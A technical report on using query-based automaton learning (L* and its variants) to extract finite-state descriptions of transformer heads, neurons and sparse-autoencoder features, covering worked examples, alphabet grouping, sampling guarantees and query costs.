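# Extracting finite-state descriptions of transformer components with query-based automaton learning

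## Automata, transformer components and complete descriptions

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that describes the parts of a neural network to explain how the network computes its outputs. In a transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, researchers mostly describe attention heads, neurons and features. They usually run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which one part responds most strongly, and write down what those passages have in common or, often, have a second language model do so. Because the description is based on a small set of examples, researchers don't know what behavior it leaves out.

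Active automaton learning is an older method from computer science for describing an unknown system. It feeds the system chosen inputs, builds a finite-state machine from the responses, and looks for inputs on which the machine and the system differ. Zetzsche's thesis *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) lists uses including finding bugs in network protocols and reverse-engineering a smartcard reader for internet banking. At its best, the method describes the system's behaviour on every input. It is an open question whether it can do this for single parts of a transformer. Researchers have mostly applied it to whole neural networks and used other methods to describe single parts.

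### Components of a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each token position, the model keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything earlier layers have added (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

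Attention heads move information from one position to another. For position $i$, a head outputs

$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual-stream vector at position $j$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices fixed by training, and the weights $A_{ij}$, which depend on the text, set how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. The heads of one layer run independently and their outputs add up. An experimenter can therefore subtract one head's output and put something else in its place.

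Neurons sit in the other half of each layer, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which treats each position separately. A neuron produces one number, its activation, and "fires" when that number is above zero. Many neurons fire on unrelated kinds of input. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the layer's activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, drawn from a large dictionary. In their main experiment, a layer of 512 neurons yielded 4,096 features, and larger dictionaries split the same features into finer ones. Features therefore depend partly on the autoencoder, unlike neurons, which are part of the model.

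In this report, "components" are heads, neurons and features. In a model that reads from left to right, a component's output at a given position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so a neuron or feature is a function from strings of tokens to numbers. A threshold turns the number into a yes or no. A head outputs a vector, so the experimenter must first choose a discrete summary, such as the class of token that receives the largest attention weight.

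### What examples leave out

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, audited explanations that GPT-4 had written for neurons of GPT-2 XL. Each explanation came with a score for how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from it. They took 300 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron fires on all and only the strings that fit it. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the test strings that fit its explanation, and only half of the strings it fired on fit the explanation. The original scores did not predict which explanations were accurate, as their correlation with the audit's accuracy measure was −0.1.

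Their example of a neuron that fires on "2000" but is explained as "year 2000 and 2001" shows why. The score came from ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five random ones. Only a random passage containing "2001" can expose the error. If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance of catching the error is about one in 2,000.

Features do better on average but have the same problem. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using descriptions. They had a language model write ten new texts resembling each feature's activating examples and counted how many made the feature fire. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from real activating examples and gave 83% of the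 real examples the same rating, so poor imitation does not explain the failures. The share of poor features may well be higher than these counts suggest, because the test excluded rare features and those that stopped firing on shortened text.

Some descriptions are too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". Other descriptions depend on the corpus used to produce them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that Bolukbasi and colleagues reached three confident but incompatible descriptions of one coordinate in the language model BERT, each from a different collection of text.

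Even the scores given to explanations can mislead. In one common test, a language model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) replaced the judge with a rule that only counts the marks. On stored tests of GPT-2 features, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969 when given the number of marks on the negative examples, compared with 0.838 for the language models. A similar rule without that number reached 0.905. The paper does not show that published rankings of features are wrong, but the absolute score on such a test is weak evidence of how good an explanation is.

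One encouraging result in this literature comes from the work on text detectors, which also used language models to turn some of its feature descriptions into regular expressions, the search patterns used in text editors. For roughly half of those features, the pattern matched the feature's firing almost perfectly. The check was informal, but the result is relevant here because regular expressions describe exactly the sets of strings that finite automata can recognise.

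### Automata and regular languages

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, a finite alphabet of symbols, and a transition function that gives the next state for each pair of current state and symbol. One state is the start state, and some states are accepting. The DFA reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts the string if the DFA is in an accepting state at the end.

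A machine that accepts exactly the binary strings with an even number of ones needs two states. Its diagram has two circles, Even and Odd. A bare arrow points to Even, the start state, and a double outline marks Even as accepting. Each circle has an arrow labelled 0 that loops back to itself and an arrow labelled 1 that leads to the other circle. On the string 1011, the machine moves to Odd, stays there on the 0, returns to Even and finishes in Odd, so it rejects the string, which has three ones.

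A Moore machine is the same device, except that each state has an output label instead of accept or reject. For a feature, the labels might be "silent", "weak" and "strong".

A language is any set of strings, and it is regular if some DFA accepts exactly its members. Each regular language has a single smallest DFA, up to the names of the states. By a theorem of John Myhill and Anil Nerode from the late 1950s, the states of this DFA correspond to groups of prefixes, or beginnings of strings. Two prefixes belong to different groups if some continuation turns one into a member of the language and the other into a non-member. A DFA must be in different states after reading them, because from the same state it would accept both completed strings or reject both. If no continuation distinguishes the prefixes, one state can serve for both. The language is regular exactly when the number of groups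 is finite. L\*, the algorithm behind most work that applies automaton learning to neural networks, finds the groups by testing prefixes with continuations.

A DFA for the "Tom" feature needs only three states and three input symbols: "Hello", "Tom" and a class for every other token. One state covers prefixes ending in "Hello", where adding "Tom" makes the feature fire. Another covers prefixes ending in "Hello Tom", where the feature is already firing. The third covers all other prefixes, so the DFA describes the feature on texts of any length. No DFA can recognize balanced brackets of unlimited depth. After five opening brackets, the continuation needs five more closing than opening brackets to restore the balance, and after six it needs six more. Each depth therefore needs its own state, but a DFA has only finitely many.

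A real model can only read inputs up to some maximum length, so the set of inputs it accepts is finite. Every finite set of strings is regular, because a DFA can store the answer for each string in a branching tree. Some DFA therefore exists for any component with a yes-or-no output, but it is only useful as a description if it is small. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ strings of ten tokens, and a tree storing all their answers would be far too large to understand.

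Bricken and colleagues use the phrase "finite state automata" more loosely, for groups of features that trigger each other through the text the model generates. In names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE, one feature fires on the capitals and makes an underscore likely, and another fires on the underscore and makes capitals likely. This describes a pattern across several features but does not specify exactly when each one fires.

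### Benchmark languages

Researchers test extraction methods on networks trained to recognise languages whose smallest DFA is already known. *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal, 2020) defines parity as the set of binary strings with an even number of ones. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (Adriaensen and Maene, 2024) uses an odd number instead, which only changes which state accepts. The Tomita grammars are seven small regular languages from 1982 that *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) describes as a standard benchmark for extraction from recurrent networks. Bounded Dyck languages contain correctly nested brackets up to a fixed depth. If 0 is the opening bracket and 1 the closing bracket, depth one allows 0101 and depth two also allows 0011.

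| Language | Strings it contains | States in the smallest DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | an even number of 1s | 2 |
| Tomita 1 | only 1s | 2 |
| Tomita 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 |
| Tomita 3 | every odd run of 1s is followed by an even run of 0s | 5 |
| Tomita 4 | no three 0s in a row | 4 |
| Tomita 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| Tomita 6 | the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of 3 | 3 |
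| Tomita 7 | some 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of which may be absent | 5 |
| Bounded Dyck, depth *n* | balanced brackets nested at most *n* deep | *n* + 2 |

The counts include, where there is one, the dead state that the machine enters once no continuation can rescue the string.

### How far a surrogate agrees

A surrogate is a simpler object, such as an automaton or a short program, that stands in for a component. The weakest evidence for a surrogate is its agreement rate, the share of sampled test inputs on which it gives the same output as the component. For components that rarely fire, this rate overstates how well the surrogate matches. If a feature fires on one token in 10,000, a surrogate that always outputs "silent" agrees with it 99.99% of the time.

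A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee is more informative. With probability at least 1−δ, the surrogate's error is at most ε on inputs from a stated distribution. The bound limits the amount of error but doesn't identify the inputs on which it occurs. It also stops applying when the inputs come from a different distribution, which is a practical worry for language models. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested Gemma-3-27B features whose labels describe a topic or meaning on the same sentences in other forms. The features failed to fire up to four times as often on Serbian versions as on English rewordings. They also failed more often on Serbian in Cyrillic than in Latin script, although the two differ only by a letter-for-letter conversion. A guarantee based on English text would have held despite these failures and could not have revealed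 them.

A complete description agrees with the component on every input in a declared domain. Huang and colleagues give their explanations this logical form: for every string in a set *Q*, the neuron fires if and only if the string fits the explanation. The explanation's scope therefore depends on the choice of *Q*. Theirs is a finite collection of test sentences, but it could also be all strings up to a certain length over a small alphabet, or all strings of any length. There are 2,047 binary strings of up to ten symbols, so a computer can try them all. Larger domains require a proof, and Adriaensen and Maene note that deciding whether an automaton and a neural network are exactly equivalent is generally intractable.

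English explanations can hardly meet this standard, because English is vague. For example, "years between 2000 and 2003" may or may not include 2003. An automaton specifies a definite output for every string over its alphabet, so one disagreement with the component is enough to show that the automaton is wrong.

### Matching a component and replacing it

All of this concerns a component's own output, and a surrogate may match that output without showing what the component does for the model. Huang and colleagues tested neurons' role in the model by intervening on them. They took a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", overwrote one neuron's activation with the value it takes for a different year, and checked whether the model gave the answer for that other year. They found no evidence that the neurons had a causal role in representing the concepts in their explanations.

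A poor surrogate can also pass a replacement test if the component has little influence on the task, since almost any surrogate would then leave the model's performance intact. Bricken and colleagues replaced all the activations of an MLP layer with their autoencoder's reconstruction and kept 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text. That figure covers the whole dictionary, and the feature activations came from the model, so it does not measure whether anyone's description of a feature is right.

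Testing the descriptions would require computing the activations from them. Bricken and colleagues estimated that having a language model do this for 100,000 features would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single text of 4,096 tokens, at 2023 prices. A DFA needs one table lookup per token. However, it outputs only yes or no, and later layers respond to the strength of the activation, so a finite-state replacement needs a Moore machine with a number attached to each state.

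## Learning one feature with L*, step by step

This example uses an invented feature that fires exactly when the text so far ends in two newlines. To keep it small, we write each newline token as n and every other token as o, so nno is two newlines followed by some other token. The smallest DFA for this feature has three states, and L\* has to find it through queries about strings.

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*. The algorithm assumes a teacher that answers its queries, which here is the feature together with the model that computes it. In a membership query, the learner submits a string and the teacher answers whether the feature fires at the end of it. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a complete DFA, and the teacher answers either yes or with a counterexample, a string on which the DFA and the feature differ.

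L* uses the second kind of query because membership queries alone are too limited. As Zetzsche recounts, Edward Moore showed that they can't determine the right DFA in finite time. Angluin then showed that they suffice if the learner knows the number of states in advance, but that the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with that number.

### The run

The learner records the answers to its queries in an observation table. Each row belongs to a prefix and each column to a suffix, and a cell holds 1 if the feature fires on the prefix followed by the suffix. Prefixes in the upper part stand for possible states. The lower part contains their one-symbol extensions, which show where the transitions lead. At the start, the empty string is the only upper prefix and the only suffix.

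| Part | Prefix | Suffix: empty |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | empty | 0 |
| Lower | n | 0 |
| Lower | o | 0 |

Before building a DFA, the learner checks that the table is closed and consistent. It is closed if every lower row has the same entries as some upper row. Otherwise, some transition leads to a state that the table does not yet have. The table is consistent if any two upper prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same symbol is added to both. Otherwise, one state would need two different transitions for the same symbol.

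Both conditions hold here because every entry is 0. Each distinct upper row becomes a state, so the first hypothesis, the "always silent" machine, has a single state that loops on both symbols and never accepts.

The learner submits the hypothesis automaton in an equivalence query, and the teacher returns the counterexample nn. L\* adds nn and its prefixes to the upper part of the observation table and makes membership queries for the new extensions.

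| Part | Prefix | Suffix: empty |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | empty | 0 |
| Upper | n | 0 |
| Upper | nn | 1 |
| Lower | o | 0 |
| Lower | no | 0 |
| Lower | nnn | 1 |
| Lower | nno | 0 |

The table is still closed but inconsistent. The empty string and n have equal rows, but appending n to each gives n, with entry 0, and nn, with entry 1. A text ending in one newline therefore needs a different state from a text ending in none. The learner adds n, the suffix that distinguishes them, as a second column.

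| Part | Prefix | Suffix: empty | Suffix: n | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | empty | 0 | 0 | A |
| Upper | n | 0 | 1 | B |
| Upper | nn | 1 | 1 | C |
| Lower | o | 0 | 0 | A |
| Lower | no | 0 | 0 | A |
| Lower | nnn | 1 | 1 | C |
| Lower | nno | 0 | 0 | A |

Now the table is closed and consistent, with three distinct rows. State A means the text does not end in a newline, B that it ends in exactly one, and C that it ends in two or more. C is the only accepting state, because its entry for the empty suffix is 1. The rows also give the transitions. From B, for instance, n leads to the row of nn, which is C, and o leads to the row of no, which is A. The teacher answers yes to the second equivalence query, so the run ends.

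The table has 14 cells but only 11 distinct strings, because some cells represent the same string. For example, the prefix n with the suffix n is the same string as the prefix nn with the empty suffix. The run therefore takes 11 membership queries, plus two equivalence queries.

L\* adds the prefixes of a counterexample along with the counterexample itself, because otherwise the next DFA could still misclassify the counterexample. If the upper part had contained nn but not n, the table would have been closed and consistent with two states, but no string would have led to the accepting one. The DFA would have kept rejecting nn, the string the teacher had just supplied. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) gives an example of the same kind of failure for a language whose only member is ab.

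Long counterexamples make the table bigger. If the teacher had returned oonn, the learner would have reached the same three states with 22 cells and 17 distinct strings. Lecture notes from the University of Oxford (2017) bound the number of queries by a polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. Counterexamples from real text can run to hundreds of tokens, so it helps to shorten them first.

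Zetzsche uses a variant by Maler and Pnueli that adds the suffixes of the counterexample as columns and leaves the upper part unchanged. On the newline feature, the columns are then the empty string, n and nn. The row for n is 0, 1, 1, which matches no upper row, so the table is not closed and the learner moves n to the upper part. It then moves nn for the same reason. This variant never needs the consistency check, but here it ends with a larger table that has 21 cells and 15 distinct strings.

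### Why the result is the smallest automaton

This follows from the Myhill–Nerode argument, limited to the continuations the learner has tried so far. If two upper rows differ in some column, any DFA that fits the table must be in different states after their prefixes. The DFA therefore needs at least as many states as there are distinct upper rows.

L\* therefore never proposes a DFA larger than the smallest correct one. If the teacher correctly accepts a proposed DFA, that DFA is as small as possible.

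Mascherbauer and Aichernig used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the algorithm also always terminates and that its result is minimal. They believe theirs is the first machine-checked correctness proof of the classical algorithm. One of their arguments shows that a counterexample always makes the table inconsistent. If the table stayed consistent, the row in the new table would equal the state of the old hypothesis at every prefix of the counterexample. The old hypothesis would then give the right answer for the whole string, so the string would not be a counterexample. Repairing the inconsistency creates at least one new distinct row. A three-state target therefore allows at most two counterexamples, and the run above needed one.

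The proof separately requires that the teacher's counterexamples be genuine and that any hypothesis it accepts be correct. The first condition is easy to meet with a network, because one more forward pass checks any proposed counterexample. If the target is regular, this condition alone guarantees that L* terminates and returns a DFA no larger than the smallest correct one. Guaranteeing that the DFA is correct also requires the second condition, which sampling cannot ensure.

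In their demonstration, Mascherbauer and Aichernig used a teacher that tried up to 500 random ten-symbol strings per equivalence query, and the learner found the correct four-state DFA. They could confirm the result because they knew the target had four states. Nobody knows the number of states for a feature in a trained model. If the tests miss every string ending in nn, L\* returns the "always silent" machine, which is wrong even though it is minimal.

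Adriaensen and Maene had to guard against a similar early stop when they learned automata from whole transformers, so they gave the learner all strings of length three as starting examples. For a single feature, the passages with the strongest activations could serve the same purpose. Researchers already collect these passages, and each one is a counterexample to the "always silent" machine.

### Turning an activation into an answer

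Adriaensen and Maene trained their networks to output labels, so a membership query takes only a forward pass. Their version of the table stores one of several labels in each cell and yields a Moore machine. For a component of a pretrained model, the experimenter has to choose the labels.

Zero is a natural cutoff for deciding whether a sparse-autoencoder feature fires. In the standard design, the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of the residual-stream vector, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero, so a feature can be said to fire when its activation is above zero. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two alternatives. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold during training and output zero for anything at or below it, so the experimenter doesn't have to pick one arbitrarily. Top-K autoencoders keep only the K largest activations, so whether a feature fires depends on how strongly the other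 features respond, and the teacher has to compute all of them to answer a question about one.

The cut can change how many states the DFA needs. *SAGE* (Han, Xu et al., 2025) describes a feature in GPT-OSS-20b that fires strongly on "terrestrial" and weakly on "aquatic" when the two words appear in the same list. With a high cut, the DFA only has to track whether the latest token is "terrestrial", but with a low cut it must also track whether "terrestrial" came earlier in the list.

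A single activation threshold may be too coarse for neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes the positive and negative activations of the same neuron separately. One neuron activates positively on "They" and its variants, and negatively on the token "a" in various contexts. A yes-or-no answer would group one of these with near-zero activations. A Moore machine can distinguish all three cases with the labels "negative", "near zero" and "positive".

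### What the teacher includes

The newline feature takes a weighted sum of the entries in one residual stream vector and applies a threshold. This computation has no memory of earlier tokens. The feature's activation depends on the previous newline only because an attention head in an earlier layer has copied that information into the residual stream. If the experimenter supplies the vector directly, there is no token sequence for an automaton to read.

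Membership queries for features and neurons therefore have to be whole strings of tokens. Han and colleagues run a complete text through the model and record the feature's activation. An automaton learned from such queries describes the feature and all the layers below it, so it can correctly predict when the feature fires without showing which layer is responsible.

Because an attention head reads a sequence of vectors, the experimenter could instead choose a few fixed vectors as the alphabet and feed them directly to the head, bypassing the layers below. This is most natural in the first layer, where a token has the same vector wherever it appears, apart from any information about position. In deeper layers, the vector for a newline varies with the preceding text, and a head may react to an artificial vector in ways that no real text would cause.

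Intermediate designs are also possible, such as replacing the outputs of some earlier heads with their averages. The automaton then describes the component in the altered model, and the definition of its domain has to include that change.

L\* also queries the empty string, for which a component has no output unless something precedes the text. Adriaensen and Maene put a special beginning symbol before every input. With a language model, the experimenter could do the same or start every query with a fixed passage. A feature may behave differently at the start of a document than in the middle, so the chosen opening is also part of the declared domain.

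### Grouping tokens into symbols

The alphabet {n, o} maps nearly the whole vocabulary to the symbol o. Many tokenizers have a single token for two consecutive newlines, which counts as o because it isn't n, but the feature fires on it. The answer to the query o is therefore "silent" if the experimenter fills in "cat" and "fires" if they fill in the double newline, and no DFA over this alphabet can fit both answers.

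Aarts, Heidarian and colleagues analyse this problem for software in *Automata Learning Through Counterexample Guided Abstraction Refinement*. They place a "mapper" between the learner and the teacher that translates each abstract symbol into a concrete input. If the grouping is too coarse, a deterministic system appears to behave at random. LearnLib, the learning software they used, then crashes, and someone has to refine the grouping. For the newline feature, adding a third symbol, d, for the double newline fixes the problem. The first table is then not closed, because the row for d contains a 1 and no upper row does. The learner moves d to the upper rows, receives the counterexample nn, and again ends with three states.

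An experimenter could easily make this mistake with a real feature. The public database Neuronpedia describes one feature of the model Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". In tests by Han and colleagues, the feature fired on "can't" but stayed at zero on "won't" and "don't". An experimenter who relied on the database's description and treated negative contractions as one symbol would get contradictory answers.

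This might go unnoticed, however. A learner that stores its answers queries each abstract string only once, and if the mapper always fills in "can't", the answers will all be consistent. The finished DFA would then be wrong about "won't", with nothing to indicate the error. The mapper should therefore pick different tokens for the same symbol, as Aarts and colleagues' mapper does randomly, and repeat some queries.

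*Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* (Ferreira, Henry and colleagues, 2023) defines a conflict as an answer that contradicts an earlier one. Standard learners cannot recover from conflicts, so practitioners usually repeat each query and take the majority answer. Ferreira and colleagues instead store the observations outside the learner and restart it from the corrected record. In their experiments with noise, this produced correct models 95.5% of the time, compared with 79.5% for the usual setup.

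These methods suit random errors, such as rounding differences that push an activation just over the threshold, but not errors caused by bad groupings. For example, the feature fires on "can't" but not on the other two contractions tested, so a majority vote would wrongly treat "can't" as noise.

Some learners refine the grouping themselves. The one in *Learning Regular Languages over Large Ordered Alphabets* (2015) keeps a separate grouping for each state and splits a group when a counterexample shows that its members behave differently. It relies on the symbols having a meaningful order, as numbers do, but token IDs have none. Tomte, the tool by Aarts and colleagues, handles systems that only test whether two data values are equal. In their login example, the mapper stores the registered name and password and reduces every later attempt to "correct login" or "wrong login". Something similar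 might work for induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Their behavior depends on whether two tokens are the same, whatever the tokens are.

### What a head outputs

For an attention head, the experimenter could record the position it attends to, the token it attends to or the vector it writes. These choices can lead to very different automata for the same head.

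The most literal way to record attention is by position, but the number of positions grows with the text, and a Moore machine has only finitely many labels. Counting back from the current token helps with some heads. For example, a head that always attends to the previous token gets the constant label "one back" and needs almost no states. Counting from the start of the text works better for a head that always attends to the first token, because that token's distance from the current one keeps growing.

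Recording only the position with the largest weight also treats the head as if it used what *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) calls leftmost-hard attention, which puts all the weight on the first of the highest-scoring positions. Trained heads usually spread their weight across several positions. If a head gives 4% of its attention to each of twenty newlines and 10% to a comma, the comma is recorded, even though newlines receive 80% of the attention.

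Adding up the weights for each class of token avoids this problem and keeps the set of labels finite, but it can make the automaton much larger. To output the previous token's class, the automaton's state must encode the classes of the last two tokens, because the current token becomes the previous one at the next step. With 100 classes, the rule "attend to the previous token" takes about 10,000 states.

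Neither record shows what the head does with the token it attends to. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) lists heads to which researchers have assigned a function, including name movers, which copy a name from earlier in the text, and copy-suppression heads, which make an earlier token less likely to appear again. A head of each kind could attend to the same name and have opposite effects on the prediction. The experimenter can distinguish them only by the vector each one writes, which is also what later layers read. To turn this vector into a label, the experimenter can project it onto one direction, such as the one that raises the probability of the name, and sort the result into bins. The automaton then describes only the head's effect along that direction.

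I would start with the vector the head writes if the aim is to replace the head, and with relative position if the aim is to test a claim about where it attends.

### Attempts so far

Three arXiv searches for papers from 2025 and 2026 found none that applied L\* to a single head, neuron or feature of a pretrained model. The searches did not cover blogs and forums, where interpretability researchers often post early results, so informal attempts may exist.

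The closest work on features is by Han and colleagues. Their system starts from the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly and has a language model propose four explanations. The model then writes a text to test each explanation, checks the resulting activation, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. They compared the results with Neuronpedia's descriptions on ten features from each of four layers in each of three models. In layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20b, the share of new texts that activated the feature as the explanation predicted rose from 0.12 with Neuronpedia's descriptions to 0.67 with theirs. In the same layer of Qwen3-4B, the increase was smaller, from 0.09 to 0.28.

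Each test text in this system works like a membership query. But the language model chooses the texts, mostly to confirm an explanation, and the system keeps no table of which combinations of prefix and suffix remain untested. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) comes closer to a search for counterexamples by using sentences that resemble those that activate the feature but don't activate it. Both methods produce descriptions in English. Neuron to Graph (2023) instead produces a graph of token patterns for each neuron, but without L\*'s equivalence queries.

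Other work extracts states from activations without queries. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, X (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a random process with four hidden states, sorted one layer's activations into four clusters and estimated how often the model moved from one cluster to another. When the visible symbols gave clear evidence of the hidden state, the estimates had an average error of 0.114, compared with 0.120 for an untrained transformer and 0.379 for shuffled labels. When the symbols were less informative, training reduced the error more, from 0.271 to 0.221.

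The same control would be easy to run for L\*, since membership queries can also be run on an untrained copy of the model. If this yields much the same automaton as the trained model, the states reflect the input and the architecture more than anything the component learned.

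## What sampling guarantees and what certainty costs

L\* assumes a teacher that can confirm that an automaton is correct on every string. A forward pass gives a transformer component's output on only one string, and no number of forward passes covers infinitely many strings. Researchers therefore replace the equivalence query with tests. Random tests take little compute and limit how often the automaton can be wrong. Systematic tests can establish that it is never wrong, but only if the researcher can say in advance the maximum number of states the correct automaton might have beyond those already found. The number of tests grows exponentially with that maximum.

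### Random strings in place of equivalence queries

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, worked out the random version. The experimenter chooses a distribution over strings, for example passages cut at random from a corpus, and two small numbers, ε and δ. When the learner proposes its *i*-th automaton, the experimenter draws

$$q_i = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i\ln 2\right)$$

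strings, rounded up, and compares the component's output on each with the automaton's. Any disagreement serves as the counterexample. If there is none, the learner stops and returns the automaton.

To see where the formula comes from, call an automaton bad if it disagrees with the component on a random string with probability at least ε. One random string then misses the error with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, and $q_i$ independent strings all miss it with probability at most

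$$(1-\varepsilon)^{q_i} \le e^{-\varepsilon q_i} = \frac{\delta}{2^i}.$$

Over all tests, these probabilities add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + … = δ. The learner therefore returns a bad automaton with probability at most δ, which is the PAC guarantee. The term *i* ln 2 makes each test stricter than the last, because every additional test is another chance for a bad automaton to pass.

With ε = δ = 0.01, the first automaton has to agree with the component on 530 strings and the tenth on 1,154. L\* never proposes more automata than the target has states, so for a target with 86 states the tests take at most about 299,000 strings in total.

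The formula doesn't depend on the size of the vocabulary or on what the component computes, so the guarantee also covers components that no DFA can describe. With a perfect teacher, a learner would never finish on such a component, because there would always be a longer counterexample (Wißmann 2026, *Formalized Run-Time Analysis of Active Learning*). A learner that uses random tests is likely to stop once the remaining errors are rare enough. For a component that tracks nested brackets, it might return an automaton that is right up to depth four and wrong beyond it, because the corpus seldom goes deeper.

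Each test needs new strings, because the learner has already used the old ones to build its automaton. Angluin, Antonopoulos and Fisman (2018), in *Query Learning of Derived ω-Tree Languages in Polynomial Time*, describe a variant that draws a single corpus at the start and checks every automaton against it. This corpus must be larger, because it has to contain a counterexample to every bad automaton the learner might propose. For 86-state automata over GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the standard counting argument gives a sample size of about 1.9 billion strings at the same ε and δ.

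### Rare inputs

Suppose a component follows a simple rule except on the one string in a million that contains a certain trigger. An automaton that follows the rule on every string has an error of 0.000001, far below ε = 0.01, so it still satisfies the guarantee. A test of 530 strings has about a 0.05% chance of including the trigger. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the experimenter needs about 3 million strings.

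Ordinary features have the same problem. If a feature fires on one string in 10,000, a sample of 530 random strings will contain a counterexample to the "always silent" machine only about 5% of the time. The learner therefore usually stops with a one-state answer that is useless but still satisfies the guarantee. The guarantee is informative only if ε is well below the rate at which the feature fires. Setting ε to a tenth of that rate raises the first test to about 530,000 strings.

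The experimenter can also draw half the test strings from passages that activate the feature and half from passages that don't. An error of at most 1% on this mixture means the automaton misses at most 2% of the activating strings, but it may also fire on up to 2% of the non-activating ones. In ordinary text, non-activating strings outnumber activating ones by 9,999 to one, so the automaton could produce about 200 false positives for every real activation. The experimenter should therefore test the two groups separately and set a much smaller ε for the non-activating strings.

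### When the inputs change

The guarantee limits the error, which is the total probability, under the chosen distribution, of the strings on which the automaton and the component differ. If a new distribution makes no string more than five times as likely, the error can grow at most fivefold, for example from 1% to 5%. If the new distribution includes strings that the old one never produced, the error has no such limit. Someone who knows the trigger from the earlier example can type it every time, which raises its probability from one in a million to 100%.

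The learner's membership queries also differ from the test distribution, because L\* builds them by joining prefixes to suffixes. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) recalls an early complaint about this from work on handwritten characters, where an algorithm's query images often looked meaningless to the people labelling them. A network produces an output for any string, so the problem is easier to overlook. Parts of the automaton may record behaviour on token sequences that nobody would write, and random tests on ordinary text hardly check those parts. Restricting queries to strings close to real examples would avoid this, but the paper reports that DFAs are still hard to learn under that restriction.

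### The number of membership queries

The learner spends most of its queries on filling its table. Let *k* be the number of symbols, *n* the number of states in the smallest correct DFA and *m* the length of the longest counterexample. L\* receives at most *n* − 1 counterexamples, and each adds up to *m* prefixes to the upper part of the table. Together with the start row, the repairs that close the table account for at most *n* more. Every upper prefix has *k* extensions in the lower part, and there are at most *n* columns. This gives at most

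$$(k+1)\,\bigl(n + m(n-1)\bigr)\,n$$

cells, or roughly $kmn^2$.

Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire removed the factor *m*. Their method replaces an initial part of the counterexample with the short prefix that the learner has stored for the state that part reaches. If nothing is replaced, the string is the counterexample itself, and the automaton's output is wrong. If everything is replaced, only a stored prefix remains, and the output is correct. A binary search finds a point in between where the output goes from wrong to correct. The rest of the counterexample from that point on is a suffix that separates two prefixes the learner had assigned to the same state. For a counterexample of 1,000 tokens, this takes about ten queries and adds one column.

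*Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning* (Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager, 2023) gives a bound of $O(kn^2 + n\log m)$ queries for the most efficient algorithms, where *O* means "up to a constant factor". These include Rivest and Schapire's algorithm; TTT, which arranges its suffixes in a tree; and L#. L#, introduced in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues, 2021), keeps all answers in one tree of strings and looks for prefixes that some continuation has already shown to be different.

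For GPT-2's vocabulary and a target with 86 states, $kn^2$ is about 372 million queries, which would take a little over four days at a thousand strings per second. With counterexamples of 100 tokens, the table of the original L\* could reach 37 billion cells, which would take about 14 months to fill at the same rate.

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Kruger and colleagues construct machines in which one symbol leads along a chain of states, while each of the other symbols jumps from a state in the first half of the chain to an arbitrary state in the second half. Every jump has about *n*/2 possible destinations, and in the worst case a membership query rules out only one of them. In the example, finding all the destinations therefore takes about 91 million queries, a quarter of $kn^2$. A failed equivalence query can save at most 42 of them. For L# itself, they prove a higher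 lower bound, which is 367 million in the example, so the estimate of 372 million is at most slightly too high for the worst machines.

Real components are probably much more regular. In the "Tom" feature, every token other than "Hello" and "Tom" has the same effect. But a learner without this information has to try all 50,257 tokens from each of the three states, which takes more than 150,000 queries. Sorting the vocabulary into 100 classes reduces $kn^2$ for 86 states to about 740,000, but the result then depends on the classes being right.

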